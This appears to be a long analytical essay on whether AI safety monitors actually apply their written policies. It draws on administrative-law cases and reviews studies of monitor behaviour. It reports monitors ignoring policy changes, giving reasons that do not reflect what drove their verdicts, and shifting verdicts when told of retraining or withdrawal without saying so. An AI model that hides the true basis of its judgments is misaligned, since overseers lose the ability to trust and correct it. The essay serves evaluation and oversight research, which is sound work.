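| Experiment | Change to the rule | Verdicts that should have flipped | Verdicts that flipped |
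|---|---|---|---|
| Alloula and colleagues | New definitions of "unsafe" | At least 15% | About 5% |
| Weng and colleagues | Strict policy to lenient policy | Unknown, perhaps about 25% | 32% to 71% |
| Bagaria and colleagues | Medical criterion reversed | Nearly all | 16.8% and 32.2% |
| Uyar, biographies | Weights reversed | All | 74.0% and 42.9% of those first judged correctly |

Measured this way, the monitors in the first experiment changed far too few verdicts, while those in the second may have changed too many. The size and kind of change probably explain much of the difference. The threshold shift altered all six grounds at once and gave the monitor a general instruction about doubtful cases. Neither policy required anything unusual of a safety-trained model, which can be cautious or relaxed about borderline cases. By contrast, one of Alloula and colleagues' definitions required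 monitors to call all content about self-harm safe, which contradicts what developers train them to do.

The strength of the model also matters, but it doesn't fully explain the results. The very low rates under reversal came from a small, old model, and a somewhat larger one did better on the biographies. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, was among the least responsive monitors in the study by Alloula and colleagues. A capable model may be good at recognizing that two sentences mean the same thing and still fail to follow a rule that conflicts with its training. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, so the exact rates may be out of date.

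### What a flip can prove

If a monitor's verdicts flip much more often after a change in the rule than on identical reruns, they depend on the rule's text, but this doesn't show that the monitor understood it. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details to their policy, such as a version number and a review date, the four small monitors flipped between 2.5% and 10.5% of their verdicts. Some of this is rerun noise, but 35 of the 43 flips went from "safe" to "unsafe", so the monitors seem to have treated a more official-looking policy as a stricter one. They could have reacted similarly to phrases such as "must not" and "no exceptions", without working out what the policy prohibited.

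A narrower change would be more revealing. Suppose the company with the prohibitive alcohol policy starts allowing advice on wine with meals but still prohibits recipes containing alcohol. A monitor that applies the new policy should change its verdict on the question about roast lamb and keep its verdict on a recipe for beef in red wine. A monitor that responds only to the more relaxed tone would probably pass both.

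Even when a verdict changes in the right direction, the evaluator can't be sure what standard the monitor applied. The Labor Board in *Allentown Mack* demanded more evidence than its announced standard required, though it might well have ruled for an employer whose evidence was overwhelming. Likewise, a monitor may become more lenient under a lenient policy and still be much stricter than the policy allows. To detect this, the evaluator needs the correct verdict for each case under each version of the rule.

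Those correct verdicts can be hard to establish. Chen and colleagues left two kinds of supposedly harmless edit out of their results because their annotators disagreed about them so often. One kind added a short explanation of something the sentence had already named, and one annotator usually thought this changed the claim. Long policies make the problem worse, because people would take far longer to check a policy with hundreds of clauses. Weng and colleagues used short policies and warn that their results may not extend to ones that long.

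A test is informative only about cases in which the two versions of the rule require different verdicts. An agent that deletes a customer's records without permission is unsafe under both the strict and the lenient policy, so an unchanged verdict in that case doesn't prove that the monitor ignored the rule.

The results also apply only to the model tested, and providers can update a model without changing its name. When Weng and colleagues collected new data from the same four small models, Gemini's excess flips after changes in sentence structure fell from 10.4% to 2.1%, and DeepSeek's score rose from 0.28 to 0.48. They suspect that the providers had changed the models in the meantime. An investigator who reruns an old case under a different rule therefore gets good evidence about the original verdict only if the same version of the model is still available.

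## Whether an AI monitor's stated reasons show that it used the rule

An evaluator could read the monitor's stated reasons instead of rerunning cases under different rules. Suppose the monitor blocks a recipe for beef in red wine and quotes the clause that prohibits recipes containing alcohol. The quotation is accurate and the verdict is right, but neither shows that the monitor used the clause to decide. The clause was in the prompt, and a competent language model can quote whichever sentence best fits a verdict it would have reached anyway.

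Whether the reasons come before or after the verdict also matters, because a language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and each piece can depend only on what came before it. The written reasons can therefore influence the verdict only if they come first, and even then the model may already have been likely to reach that verdict when it began to write them.

A close fit between reasons and verdict doesn't prove that the monitor used the rule either. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two fairly small models assess answers to medical and scientific questions, and asked a larger model whether each written critique supported the accompanying verdict. In seven of eight settings, critiques written after the verdict supported it more often than critiques written before it, even though the later critiques could not have influenced the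 verdict.

### Citing a rule and following it

People also cite rules that did not decide the case. The legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had 31 US federal judges decide a simulated war crimes appeal. Half the judges received a precedent for upholding the conviction, and half received one for overturning it. Some read about a remorseful defendant who had worked for reconciliation after the war, others about one who ridiculed the tribunal. The defendant's character was legally irrelevant, but the judges ruled for the sympathetic man more often and gave the precedent little weight. According to Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026), none of them mentioned sympathy in their written reasons (this Posner is a law professor, not the judge in *Bjornson*).

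Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o, which followed the precedent and disregarded sympathy, as law students had done in an earlier version of the experiment. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its explanations, the students in 63% and the federal judges in 61%. The students followed the precedent much more than the judges did but cited it about as often, so GPT-4o's high citation rate is little evidence that it followed the precedent. The stronger evidence is that its decisions changed when the precedent changed.

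A model can cite a detailed policy in support of either verdict. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two models moderated posts under the rules of the social network Bluesky. When they disagreed about whether a post was rude, one model more often cited the definition of rudeness and the other more often cited the exceptions. Annotators compared how well each model's citations supported its decision. Across all the disagreements, they preferred the first model's citations 51% of the time, so the two models had evidently supported their opposing decisions about equally well.

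### An influence that the reasoning did not mention

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that AI monitors leave out of their reasoning, as the federal judges left out sympathy. They assembled 1,520 chatbot responses. Some were harmless, some were plainly harmful and some were refusals. Others were ambiguous, such as an accurate account, without the usual safety warnings, of which household chemicals react together. Three models judged every response safe or unsafe under four different prompts, for a total of 18,240 judgments.

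One prompt gave no context. The second warned that models with low scores would be retrained, the third warned that they would be permanently withdrawn, and the fourth said that models with high scores would reach millions of users. These consequences have no bearing on whether a response is safe.

The largest effect on the two safety benchmarks was in DeepSeek-R1-32B's judgments of one set of ambiguous responses. The model flagged 33.1% of them as unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% under the prompt about millions of users, a drop of 9.8 percentage points. The study's abstract links this figure to the threats of retraining and withdrawal, but it came from the prompt about millions of users, which gave a monitor the most reason to be careful. When low scores had consequences, the largest drop on those benchmarks was 7.1 points.

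Most of the effects were much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points, but a plain average of their detailed results gives 0.3 to 2.6. Of the 72 comparisons, 46 moved toward leniency, 16 moved toward strictness and 10 did not change. Nearly all of the imbalance toward leniency came from one of the two benchmarks. The researchers did not rerun the neutral prompt to measure noise, so chance may explain some of the shifts, especially for DeepSeek-R1-32B, which ran with some randomness.

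DeepSeek-R1-32B writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers searched this reasoning for any sign that the model had considered the consequences of its verdicts, and found none in 4,560 judgments. If that is right, reading the reasoning would not have revealed that the consequences influenced the verdicts, and only comparing the verdicts did. But the search used a fixed list of words and phrases, so it could have missed a paraphrase. The list also included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which ought to turn up occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful content, so a count of zero may mean that the search did not work properly.

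The monitors in this study had no written policy to apply, only the labels "safe" and "unsafe". The study therefore concerns an improper influence rather than a neglected rule, but a monitor's written reasons could omit its prior in the same way.

Asking the model afterward may not help. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted hints in models' reasoning that led them to leave something out of their answers, then asked them why. The models tended not to disclose the hints.

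### Predicting the verdict from the monitor's own scores

Some monitors score each criterion separately before giving an overall verdict, so researchers can measure how far the scores account for the verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) call this measure schematic adherence in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*. In their study, four models compared chatbot answers to difficult questions on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict, all on five-point scales.

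The researchers fitted an equation that predicts the overall verdict *o* from the five criterion scores, *f*₁ to *f*₅:

predicted *o* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*f*₁ + *b*₂*f*₂ + *b*₃*f*₃ + *b*₄*f*₄ + *b*₅*f*₅.

The weights *b* take whatever values bring the predictions closest to the model's actual verdicts. Schematic adherence is then

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences between the verdicts and their average).

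*R*² is 1 if the scores predict every verdict exactly and 0 if they predict no better than guessing the average verdict every time. The researchers also tried an equation with squares and products of the scores, in case a model combined the criteria in a more complicated way, and kept the higher *R*². For GPT-4o-mini, the simple equation gave 0.703 and the complicated one gave 0.738, which leaves 26.2% of the variation in its verdicts unexplained.

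| Model | Variation in verdicts that its own scores leave unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

When DeepSeek-R1-32B answered without reasoning, its five scores together barely predicted its verdict, so they explain its decision poorly. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many models fail to apply the criteria as instructed. Part of the gap may be legitimate, though, because the prompt told the models to reflect on how much each criterion mattered for the kind of question at hand. An equation with one fixed set of weights would poorly predict the verdicts of a model that rightly gave correctness more weight for a math problem and style more weight for a poem. These are also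 older models, and the researchers tested them on a single benchmark.

A high *R*² would not prove that the criteria produced the verdict. A model could form a general impression first and then fill in five scores to match, much as Ross's staff in the census case looked for a reason after he had decided to add the question. Those scores would also predict the verdict very well. Most pairs of criteria had scores with correlations above 0.93, which is what one would expect if the model worked this way.

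### Irrelevant labels and evidence fixed in advance

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tests whether models' verdicts and explanations follow the evidence or an irrelevant label. The researchers showed five small open models pairs of summaries that the same language model had written as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one saw no clear winner in 94 of them, the other in 92. Without labels, the five models split roughly evenly between the two summaries. The researchers then labeled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the output of an older kind of program. Three of the five models chose the summary labeled as the language model's in all 1,000 cases.

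Each model also had to explain its choice in a few sentences. If the explanation was that the winning summary was more accurate or fluent, it was misleading, because the label had evidently determined the choice.

The study's direct measurements of the explanations are less convincing. When a verdict stayed the same after a label appeared, the explanation changed by about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible), which seems implausibly large for two short defenses of the same choice. Another score measured whether the wording leaned toward the label, with 0.5 meaning that it leaned neither way. One model scored 0.43 and three others scored at most 0.10. The labels clearly changed the verdicts, but these measurements give little sign that the explanations echoed the labels.

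In one of the two remedies they tried, Tapwal and colleagues told the models to work through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. This often made the models follow the label more. Qwen2.5-7B chose the first summary in 168 of 1,000 cases without labels, calling most of the others ties, and in 867 with labels.

The other remedy made the model write down its evidence before scoring, as notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts, which it could not change later. The model then scored the summaries from the notes alone and derived its verdict from the scores. Under this procedure, Qwen2.5-7B preferred the first summary in 58 cases without labels and 68 with them. The researchers also gave the models false labels and then corrected the labels. After the correction, the models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts under the other two procedures, but only 5%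 to 22% when they had written down their evidence first.

This is a large improvement, though the test was favorable. With fixed evidence and no labels, the models called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties. That was usually right because the summaries were so similar, but a model that nearly always answers "tie" can seldom follow a label, and these pairs can't show whether it would still notice a real difference. The study also gives no confidence intervals. Fixing the evidence would make it harder for an AI monitor to misdescribe the conduct to suit a verdict, but the monitor could still quote the wine question word for word and then judge it by its own prior.

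### The same verdict for different reasons

A monitor can agree with an expert while applying a different standard. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with clinicians who had checked whether chatbots' medical answers left out anything a patient needed to know. Both the clinician and the model judged one answer, about lifting weights during pregnancy, to be incomplete. The clinician's reason was that it lacked a warning against weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the model's was that it lacked advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions that make exercise unsafe, such as preeclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy.

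In 8,725 comparisons, the model and the clinician both called the answer incomplete. Their reasons identified the same core omission in 24.6% of these comparisons, partly overlapped in 45.2% and were entirely different in 30.2%. When both called an answer complete, their reasons matched in about half the cases.

Different reasons don't prove that the model was wrong, since one answer can have several real omissions. GPT-5 Mini, which sorted the reasons into these groups, was also one of the three models under test. The models were at best slightly better than chance at telling complete answers from incomplete ones, so much of the agreement was probably luck. Still, a buyer who saw only the rate of agreement with clinicians would count the pregnancy case as a success, even though a system that rewrote the answer to address the model's stated reason would have left out the warning about dropped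 weights.

### What reasons are good for

People can check a monitor's stated reasons against the record. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes two explanations for the same correct verdict, that an answer giving a travel time of about 6.62 hours was better than one giving about five minutes. One explanation identified the faulty unit conversion in the second answer. The other accepted five minutes as correct and preferred the first answer largely for its presentation, a mistake that a reader who saw only the verdict would have missed.

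Reasons can also reveal that a monitor's verdict doesn't follow from its own findings, just as the tribunal's reasons in *DVRL* showed that its findings called for a comparison it never made. A verdict without reasons can't reveal this. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models checked factual claims against evidence and were told they could answer that the evidence conflicted. They sometimes chose one side when the correct answer was that the evidence conflicted. The verdicts didn't show whether a model had missed the conflict or had recognized it and ruled anyway, so the researchers had to question each model again about the same evidence, without showing it the earlier verdict.

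Asking for reasons may make verdicts slightly more consistent. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) measured agreement between models from different companies on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the models wrote a rationale before the verdict, agreement rose from 0.55 to 0.64 with rules in Korean and from 0.71 to 0.78 with rules in English. This doesn't necessarily mean the models attended more closely to the rule, since models from different companies can share a prior.

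Reasons let the person affected by a decision respond to it. A user who learns that a monitor blocked a command as "Data Exfiltration" can answer that the files were going to the company's own server. But a true reason may be incomplete. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had language models explain refusals by rule-based systems. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and also owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough to exclude them. The model mentioned only the assets. If the family reduced them and applied again, the system would refuse the application again because of the home.

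The strongest models did much better. In 92% to 99% of refusals with several reasons, their explanations pointed to changes that could win approval. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct was almost useless for finding the failures, but a strong model could find them when Arunkumar V asked it whether acting on the explanation would work. Ordinary software had made these decisions, so the researcher could calculate every ground for a refusal and compare the explanation with the full list. An AI monitor that reaches its own verdict provides no such list.

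### Which claims need a test

A monitor's stated reasons are better evidence that it failed to apply its rule than that it succeeded. The reasons alone can show that it misdescribed the conduct, misquoted the policy, contradicted its own findings or used a different standard. If the monitor allows the wine question on the ground that wine with dinner is harmless, it has relied on a consideration the prohibitive policy excludes, and the verdict is unjustified regardless of what else happened inside the model.

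A monitor's reasons can also show that its verdict is justified, if the clause it quotes covers the conduct. That may satisfy a person who wants to know why the monitor blocked a command, and it is close to what Canadian courts ask of officials under *Vavilov*. But the monitor could still have reached a justified verdict from its prior, without using the rule.

Only a test that changes the input can show that the verdict depended on the rule, that nothing else influenced it, or that the monitor would follow a new rule, because these claims concern what the monitor would have done with a different input. An evaluator who doubts the quotation in the recipe case can delete every clause that covers the recipe and run the case again several times. If the monitor then passes the recipe, the policy affected the verdict. If it still blocks the recipe and quotes another clause unrelated to alcohol,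 the first quotation did not explain the verdict.

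## Whether the legal doctrines allow AI monitors to count as oversight

Tests that change the rule can show how far a monitor's verdicts depend on its policy, but not whether an organization that relies on the monitor has real oversight. None of the courts discussed so far had to answer that question, and lawyers disagree about what applying a rule involves. Some think it requires a mind, so a machine can only assist a person. Others would accept any overseer whose verdicts respond to the rule and the facts in the right way. Still others care only about how often the verdicts are right.

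Two hypothetical monitors help to compare these views. Both work under the prohibitive alcohol policy. The first never uses the policy but correctly blocks a teenager's question about how to buy whiskey, because it was trained to treat underage drinking as harmful. The second applies the policy but wrongly passes a recipe for coq au vin, because it fails to detect that the dish contains wine.

### Consideration as a mental act

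The Australian cases support the view that consideration requires a mind. The appeal judges in *Tickner* required the minister to apply his own mind to the documents, and the majority in *Pintarich* found that no decision had been made because nobody had reached the conclusion stated in the letter. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, relies on *Tickner* to argue that thinking about a case is a duty officials cannot delegate to a machine.

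Pasquale's main example is a plan in Nevada to use a Google AI service in disputes over unemployment benefits. The software would analyze the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would then sign or revise. The state hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. Referees might sign drafts that contain mistakes, and a court might be unable to correct them because it has to defer to the referee's findings of fact. But Pasquale would object even to accurate drafts if nobody had thought about the claim. A law clerk who drafts a ruling has some experience of the claimant's world, whereas a language model predicts words. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes a similar complaint about using language models to interpret legal texts, which it calls "Potemkin interpretation", meaning a facade with nothing behind it.

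This argument holds that a person who loses a benefit is owed a judgment by somebody who can understand the loss and answer for it, even if machines do the work well. Pasquale accepts automation in simple, low-stakes cases, such as ticketing a driver whom a camera filmed running a red light, as long as people can appeal to a human reasonably soon. Many verdicts by AI monitors would fit this exception, such as blocking one command in a coding session, which usually delays the user by a few minutes. Closing a driver's account has higher stakes because the driver can lose their livelihood.

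On this view neither imaginary monitor considers anything, so the difference between them has no legal significance and the view doesn't help an operator choose between them. The cases also support this view less firmly than the quotations suggest. Pasquale cites Justice Kiefel's statement in *Tickner* that a mere summary of the submissions is not enough, but in *McQueen* the High Court of Australia allowed a minister acting under a different statute to rely on an accurate summary. Judges who speak of minds also have to decide on outward evidence, such as the 43 minutes in *Carrascalao*. Pasquale concedes that it may be very difficult to find out afterward whether an official considered the losing side's arguments or left them to a machine.

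### Consideration as responsiveness

One could instead define consideration by its effects. An overseer considers a rule if its verdicts change when a change in the rule or the facts requires it, and otherwise stay the same. A machine that reliably behaves this way would qualify. This definition fits well with the requirement in *Allentown Mack* that an agency actually apply the standard it announces, since a court can compare the announced standard with the applied one without a theory of the mind. Weng and colleagues use a very similar idea when they ask whether a monitor is right for the right reason.

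In the legal literature, *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) comes close to this position. It argues that human supervision cannot rescue an unsuitable tool, and that officials should use a tool only if they can show that it takes the right considerations into account in the right way. It also rejects opaque software, even when a person makes the final decision, because officials who cannot see the reasons for a prediction do not know how much weight to give it. Changing the input and watching the output would meet only part of this stricter requirement.

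An operator can use responsiveness to tell the two monitors apart. The monitor that blocks the whiskey question is not responsive, because its verdicts would stay the same if the company switched to the permissive policy. The monitor that passes the coq au vin applies the policy and is wrong only about the dish. Its operator could correct that mistake with a list of dishes that contain alcohol, but more information about food would not make the first monitor apply its policy.

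The definition needs some care because a verdict can have two sufficient causes. Suppose a monitor uses its policy to block the whiskey question, but would have blocked it by its prior if the policy had been missing. Deleting the policy leaves the verdict unchanged, so the monitor appears to have ignored a policy it used. The evaluator can avoid this mistake only by looking at many cases, including some where the policy and the prior disagree.

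Neglect is harder to prove when officials have discretion. They may often lawfully give a factor no weight, so a decision that does not respond to the factor does not prove that they ignored it. Responsiveness is therefore a better test for fixed prohibitions than for open-ended judgments. It also can't be the only test, because a monitor could respond correctly to every policy change and still misidentify too many dishes to be reliable.

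### Accuracy as the only requirement

In 2016, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin came close to treating accuracy as enough in the case of Eric Loomis. The judge who sentenced Loomis to six years in prison had cited his scores from a commercial program that predicts reoffending. The program's maker kept its methods secret. According to *Supervising Automated Decisions*, the court held that Loomis had no right to see how the program worked. It was enough that outside studies had verified the program's statistical accuracy and that he could see his own answers and scores. But the court added that the score must not be the deciding factor in a sentence, a limit that would make little sense if only accuracy mattered.

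Research on bail gives the view firmer support. New York law required judges to base bail decisions solely on the risk that the defendant would flee. Posner and Saran describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, whose statistical model predicted this risk much better than the judges did from the same information. The researchers estimated that using the model could reduce jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. Many of the judges had apparently also considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge, although the statute excluded both.

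A similar claim about sentencing is weaker. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that models' sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, and suggests that the models may be more accurate. But an overseer that always gave a typical sentence would score well even if that sentence were wrong. The measure shows consistency, and the study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence.

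The best argument for this view is that people subject to oversight mostly want correct verdicts, which human overseers often fail to provide. In Anthropic's study, the monitor in Claude Code stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. A user whose files the monitor saved has little reason to care whether it relied on the written rule or on its training.

By this standard, the monitor that blocks the whiskey question is acceptable and the one that allows the coq au vin question has failed. That ranking is reasonable as long as the policy and the kinds of question stay the same, but it could reverse if either changes.

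### How judges and language models compare

It would be unfair to reject AI monitors for ignoring their rules if human overseers seldom follow theirs either, and the war crimes appeal discussed earlier gives some reason to think they seldom do. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) found that the precedent had no detectable effect on the federal judges, while the rates at which the judges upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45%. Law professors asked beforehand to predict the result had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character. When the researchers gave the same case to 91 law students, in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), the law influenced the students' decisions and sympathy did not.

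Posner and Saran first reported in January 2025 that GPT-4o behaved like the students. It differed most from the judges when the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges upheld it only 40% of the time. But GPT-4o still upheld about 76% of convictions when the precedent favored reversal, compared with 98% when it favored conviction. GPT-4o was free to depart from the precedent, which was persuasive rather than binding, but these figures show that its decisions depended only moderately on the rule.

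GPT-4o's use of the precedent also depended on the prompt. In one variation, Posner and Saran told the model that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. Sympathy still made no significant difference to its decisions, but the effect of the precedent disappeared. GPT-4o nevertheless cited precedent in 89% of its explanations.

Some newer models did respond to sympathy. Four of the eight runs in which models received all the documents in full showed an effect, though in one of the four the model was harsher on the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the relevant details because it received summaries. This is doubtful, because they summarized only the precedent and the trial judgment. GPT-4o received the full text of the facts and the briefs, which described the defendant's character.

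The second experiment in *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) used a more ordinary dispute, which Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 federal judges. A woman was severely injured in a car accident while her friend was driving. Her damages for pain and suffering came to $750,000, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not. The judges had to decide which state's law applied. Some sat in Wyoming, which uses the law of the place where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, which uses the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. The experimenters took this to be the state where both friends lived, which was never the state where the accident happened.

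The judges chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, and GPT-5 did so in all 200 runs. Sympathy for either party had no significant effect on the judges or the model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, while older models varied widely.

| Decision-maker | Correct state's law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
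| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

GPT-4.1 is a real example of a model that was right for the wrong reason. It was correct in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case, so it must have always chosen the state where the friends lived. Posner and Saran suggest that it treated this as the correct answer whatever the governing law. If they had tested it only on the South Dakota cases, it would have seemed as reliable as GPT-5.

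Someone who cares only about accuracy could reply that the South Dakota test was too narrow and that testing in both states exposes the fault. That is true, but it brings the accuracy view close to the responsiveness view, because a monitor that gives accurate verdicts under many different rules, including rules that contradict its prior, must be responding to them. The remaining disagreement is whether an evaluator may test the monitor only under the current rule.

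The judges' 52% may understate how well they followed the law. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard allowed only one answer, because it lists several connections for a court to weigh. The judges may also have disliked the limit on damages, which they applied in 31% of cases, although the experimenters' reading of the law required it in 46%. In a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asks whether anyone would want law students as judges, since they too apply the law rigidly. This defense of the judges doesn't apply to most AI monitors, because an operator that writes a flat prohibition has not asked the monitor to soften it.

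GPT-5's perfect score is evidence that a strong model can follow a stated rule when its training doesn't favor a particular answer. Training probably does little to make a model favor Kansas law over Nebraska law. Following a policy is harder for monitors when it calls for verdicts that safety training discourages. In such cases, the monitors that Alloula and colleagues tested mostly kept their old verdicts.

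### The duty to find out

English law also asks whether the person who relied on the information had good enough grounds for relying on it. The leading case concerned a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. As Huq recounts, the council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools, which take pupils of all abilities. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which left it little time to select pupils for the coming year. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the new plan unworkable and ordered the council to carry out the original one. The law allowed such an order only if the council was acting unreasonably.

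The House of Lords ruled against the education secretary in 1976. Lord Diplock considered whether the secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The secretary also had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

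Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should have to inquire into the system as well as the individual case, and should have a rational basis for thinking the system suitable and reliable. How much inquiry this takes would depend on the statute and on how far the official relies on the system. The two imaginary monitors show why the official should consider both suitability and reliability. The monitor that blocks the whiskey question may be reliable under today's policy, but it is unsuitable for an organization that expects to change that policy. Although the monitor that passes the coq au vin is suitable, it may not be reliable enough.

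A public body that used a monitor could fail either of Lord Diplock's questions. It might ask how well the monitor scores on a standard benchmark instead of whether the monitor's verdicts follow the body's own policy. Or it might ask the right question but accept the seller's assurance as the answer.

The courts have kept this duty modest, however. After archaeologists found King Richard III's skeleton under a Leicester car park in 2012, the *Plantagenet Alliance*, a group that represented some of his distant relatives, wanted the government to reconsider its permission to rebury him in that city. UK Human Rights Blog's *Richard III* (2014) summarizes the judgment against the group. The public body decides what inquiries to make, and a court may intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought them sufficient, not merely because more would have been sensible. The missing information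 must be so important that deciding without it was irrational. The minister already knew the competing views. The king had no surviving children, and descendants of his other relatives might number in the millions, so further inquiry would have added nothing significant.

According to Huq, the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. In the 2025 edition of the textbook *Administrative Law*, Craig suggests more searching review where a system threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq would keep the existing standard, because when an official relies heavily on a system, information about that system becomes central to the decision. Challenges under this standard do sometimes succeed, and *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* gives examples from planning, homelessness, asylum housing and taxation. But Craig's concern is reasonable. Under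 *Plantagenet Alliance*, a court could well excuse a public body that had tested a monitor's accuracy but never tested it with a changed rule, on the ground that the further test was desirable but not required.

The public body's best defense in that case would be that experts disagreed about whether the test was necessary. That defense weakens as evidence accumulates that monitors can score well without using their rule. The test could also reveal something very important, unlike another survey of the king's relatives. The duty binds only public bodies, but a private company could adopt the same standard voluntarily, or a regulator could impose it. Test results would then be the natural way to prove compliance.

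### The other legal tests applied to a monitor

The test of mandatory factors transfers well to AI monitors. In *Peko-Wallsend*, the court could compare the minister's summary with the department's file and find what was missing. An evaluator can remove or change the clauses of a monitor's policy one at a time and see which ones never affect a verdict. This is more informative than comparing documents, because an item in the minister's summary might still have played no part in the decision.

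The tests of genuine consideration apply only partly to AI monitors. The time a monitor spends on a file is useless as evidence of consideration, because a model can process a long file far faster than any official. But *Plaintiff M1* requires the decision-maker to read, identify, understand and evaluate a submission, and researchers can test a monitor for something similar. For example, asking the monitor whether a recipe contains alcohol tests whether it has identified the relevant fact, and changing the policy tests whether it applies the policy to that fact.

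*Allentown Mack* fits monitors best, because a monitor's prior is a standard that the operator has not announced. The rule against acting under dictation is also relevant, because the prior comes from the company that trained the model. An operator might reply that it chose the model, just as the Audit Commission chose to rely on another inspectorate in the Ealing case. But that inspectorate had its own legal duty to rate social care, and a model's developer has no comparable duty to decide what an operator's policy should prohibit. If the developer's standard overrides the policy without the operator's knowledge, the case is closer to *Lavender*.

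The law on fettered discretion matters only where a policy leaves room for exceptions. Under *British Oxygen*, officials with a firm policy must still listen to anyone with something new to say. A monitor can meet a similar requirement only if the new information reaches it. The South African applicants had no way to tell the software that the money in their accounts was borrowed, so a better model alone would not have helped them.

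American courts' reluctance to question officials has no good equivalent for monitors, because it rests on respect for the people who decide cases, and a program has no such standing to protect. There is also little reason to presume that a monitor followed its policy. That presumption is a fair starting point for officials, who have taken on a public duty, but experiments have repeatedly found monitors that do not respond to their rules as they should.

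### Where a monitor differs from an official

A court cannot rerun an official's decision under a different statute, so judges work with indirect evidence and leave the burden of proof on the challenger, who often loses for lack of evidence. An evaluator can rerun a monitor on the same case under another rule, and so has less excuse for deciding on indirect evidence alone. Posner and Saran accept the criticism of their own method that repeated runs of one model resemble repeated answers from one person rather than answers from many people. The same limitation applies here, and it is acceptable for an evaluator who wants to learn about one particular monitor, but the results provide little evidence about a different model.

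The second difference is scale. Human officials differ, so an applicant whom one treats badly may do better with another. A monitor's fault tends to recur in every similar case. Suppose a monitor checks a million posts a day, and its policy and its prior disagree on 1% of them. If it always follows the prior, it gives 10,000 wrong verdicts a day, and appeals to a second copy of the same model will probably fail. Court review is a poor way to find such a fault, because courts usually correct one decision at a time and may excuse an error that made no difference to the outcome. The operator, however, can find it with one well-designed test and perhaps repair it everywhere at once.

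The analogy fails most seriously on responsibility. A minister can be summoned before parliament, lose office or have to defend a decision in court, but a monitor faces no such consequences and cannot answer for its verdict. The mental-act view is most persuasive here. Posner makes a similar point in the University of Chicago Law School lecture, saying that when a case could go either way, he wants "a human to flip the coin" so that people can argue about it. In the humanities case, Judge McMahon likewise treated ChatGPT's classifications as the government's own once officials had adopted them.

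A monitor can still do the checking, but it counts as oversight only if a person or organization with the authority to oversee is accountable for its verdicts. Naming such a person is not enough. A Nevada referee who signs every draft in five minutes would be legally responsible for the rulings without knowing whether the software had applied the state's law. The referee, or the agency that supplied the software, would need evidence that the software applies that law.

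## Evidence a regulator could demand

Existing law would give officials like the Nevada referee little help in deciding what evidence to ask for. The European Union, Canada and the United States all make some organizations test and document their automated systems, but the requirements mostly concern accuracy, bias and human control.

### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act makes the most detailed demands, mainly of systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A monitor that evaluates employees' conduct could fall into this class, but one that checks a coding agent's commands usually would not. The National Law Review reported that an amendment postponed the start of the high-risk rules from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation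 of the EU AI Act* gives August 2, 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

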